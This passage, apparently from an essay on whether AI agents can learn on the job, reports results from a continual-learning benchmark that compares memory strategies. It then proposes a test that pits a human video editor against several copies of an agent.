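Agents now work for far longer than they did when Patel wrote his essay. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle that year already looked too cautious by early March. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a week on largely autonomous genomics research, in which it assembled data on millions of cells from 138 species and trained a model that beat one 100 times larger, recently published in *Science*. According to the payments company Stripe, Fable 5 made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. At ten tokens a line, that code is about 500 times as long as a million-token context window, so the agent must have read selectively.

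These results show that a model with fixed weights isn't limited to short tasks, but they don't show that doing one genomics project would make it better at a second, which is what Patel means by learning on the job.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested that. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

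To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with its memory wiped after every question. They calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The table gives the average gain for some of the systems, with the margin of error and the cost of a run.

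| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| History, compacted when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Automatically retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Its full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Its full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
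| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| A playbook updated after each question (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than special memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE but not for Mem0, which did as well as the full history with the same model. Agents often held on to a wrong early belief even after feedback contradicted it. No system learned much in a task about patient survival, although experts had judged the pattern learnable.

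The results support Patel in part, since every system missed most of the possible improvement. But nobody knows how much a person would have gained. The project's public page, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, says a human baseline is under way for some tasks. In late November the page still listed the same 12 systems, without scores for GPT-6 or Fable 5. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights, so their results can't show whether such a method would do better.

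### A test that would separate the two views

Suppose a company hires a video editor and starts using an AI agent on the same day, and gives both the same corrections for six months. It then has new episodes edited by the person, a fresh copy of the agent, a copy with the full record and notes, and a copy whose weights were trained on that record.

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| The copy with the record matches the person, and training the weights adds nothing | Long inputs and notes are enough |
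| The copy with the record stops improving early, while the trained copy keeps up with the person | Patel is right that the weights have to change |
| Both copies improve much more slowly than the person | Models need a better way of learning, as Sutskever argues |

The fresh copy shows how much the agent could do without any experience of the job. The new episodes would have to include problems that no earlier correction had covered, since otherwise the agent could succeed just by searching the record well. The company should also repeat the test with a programmer, because Amodei could be right about jobs that leave a full written record and Patel right about the rest.
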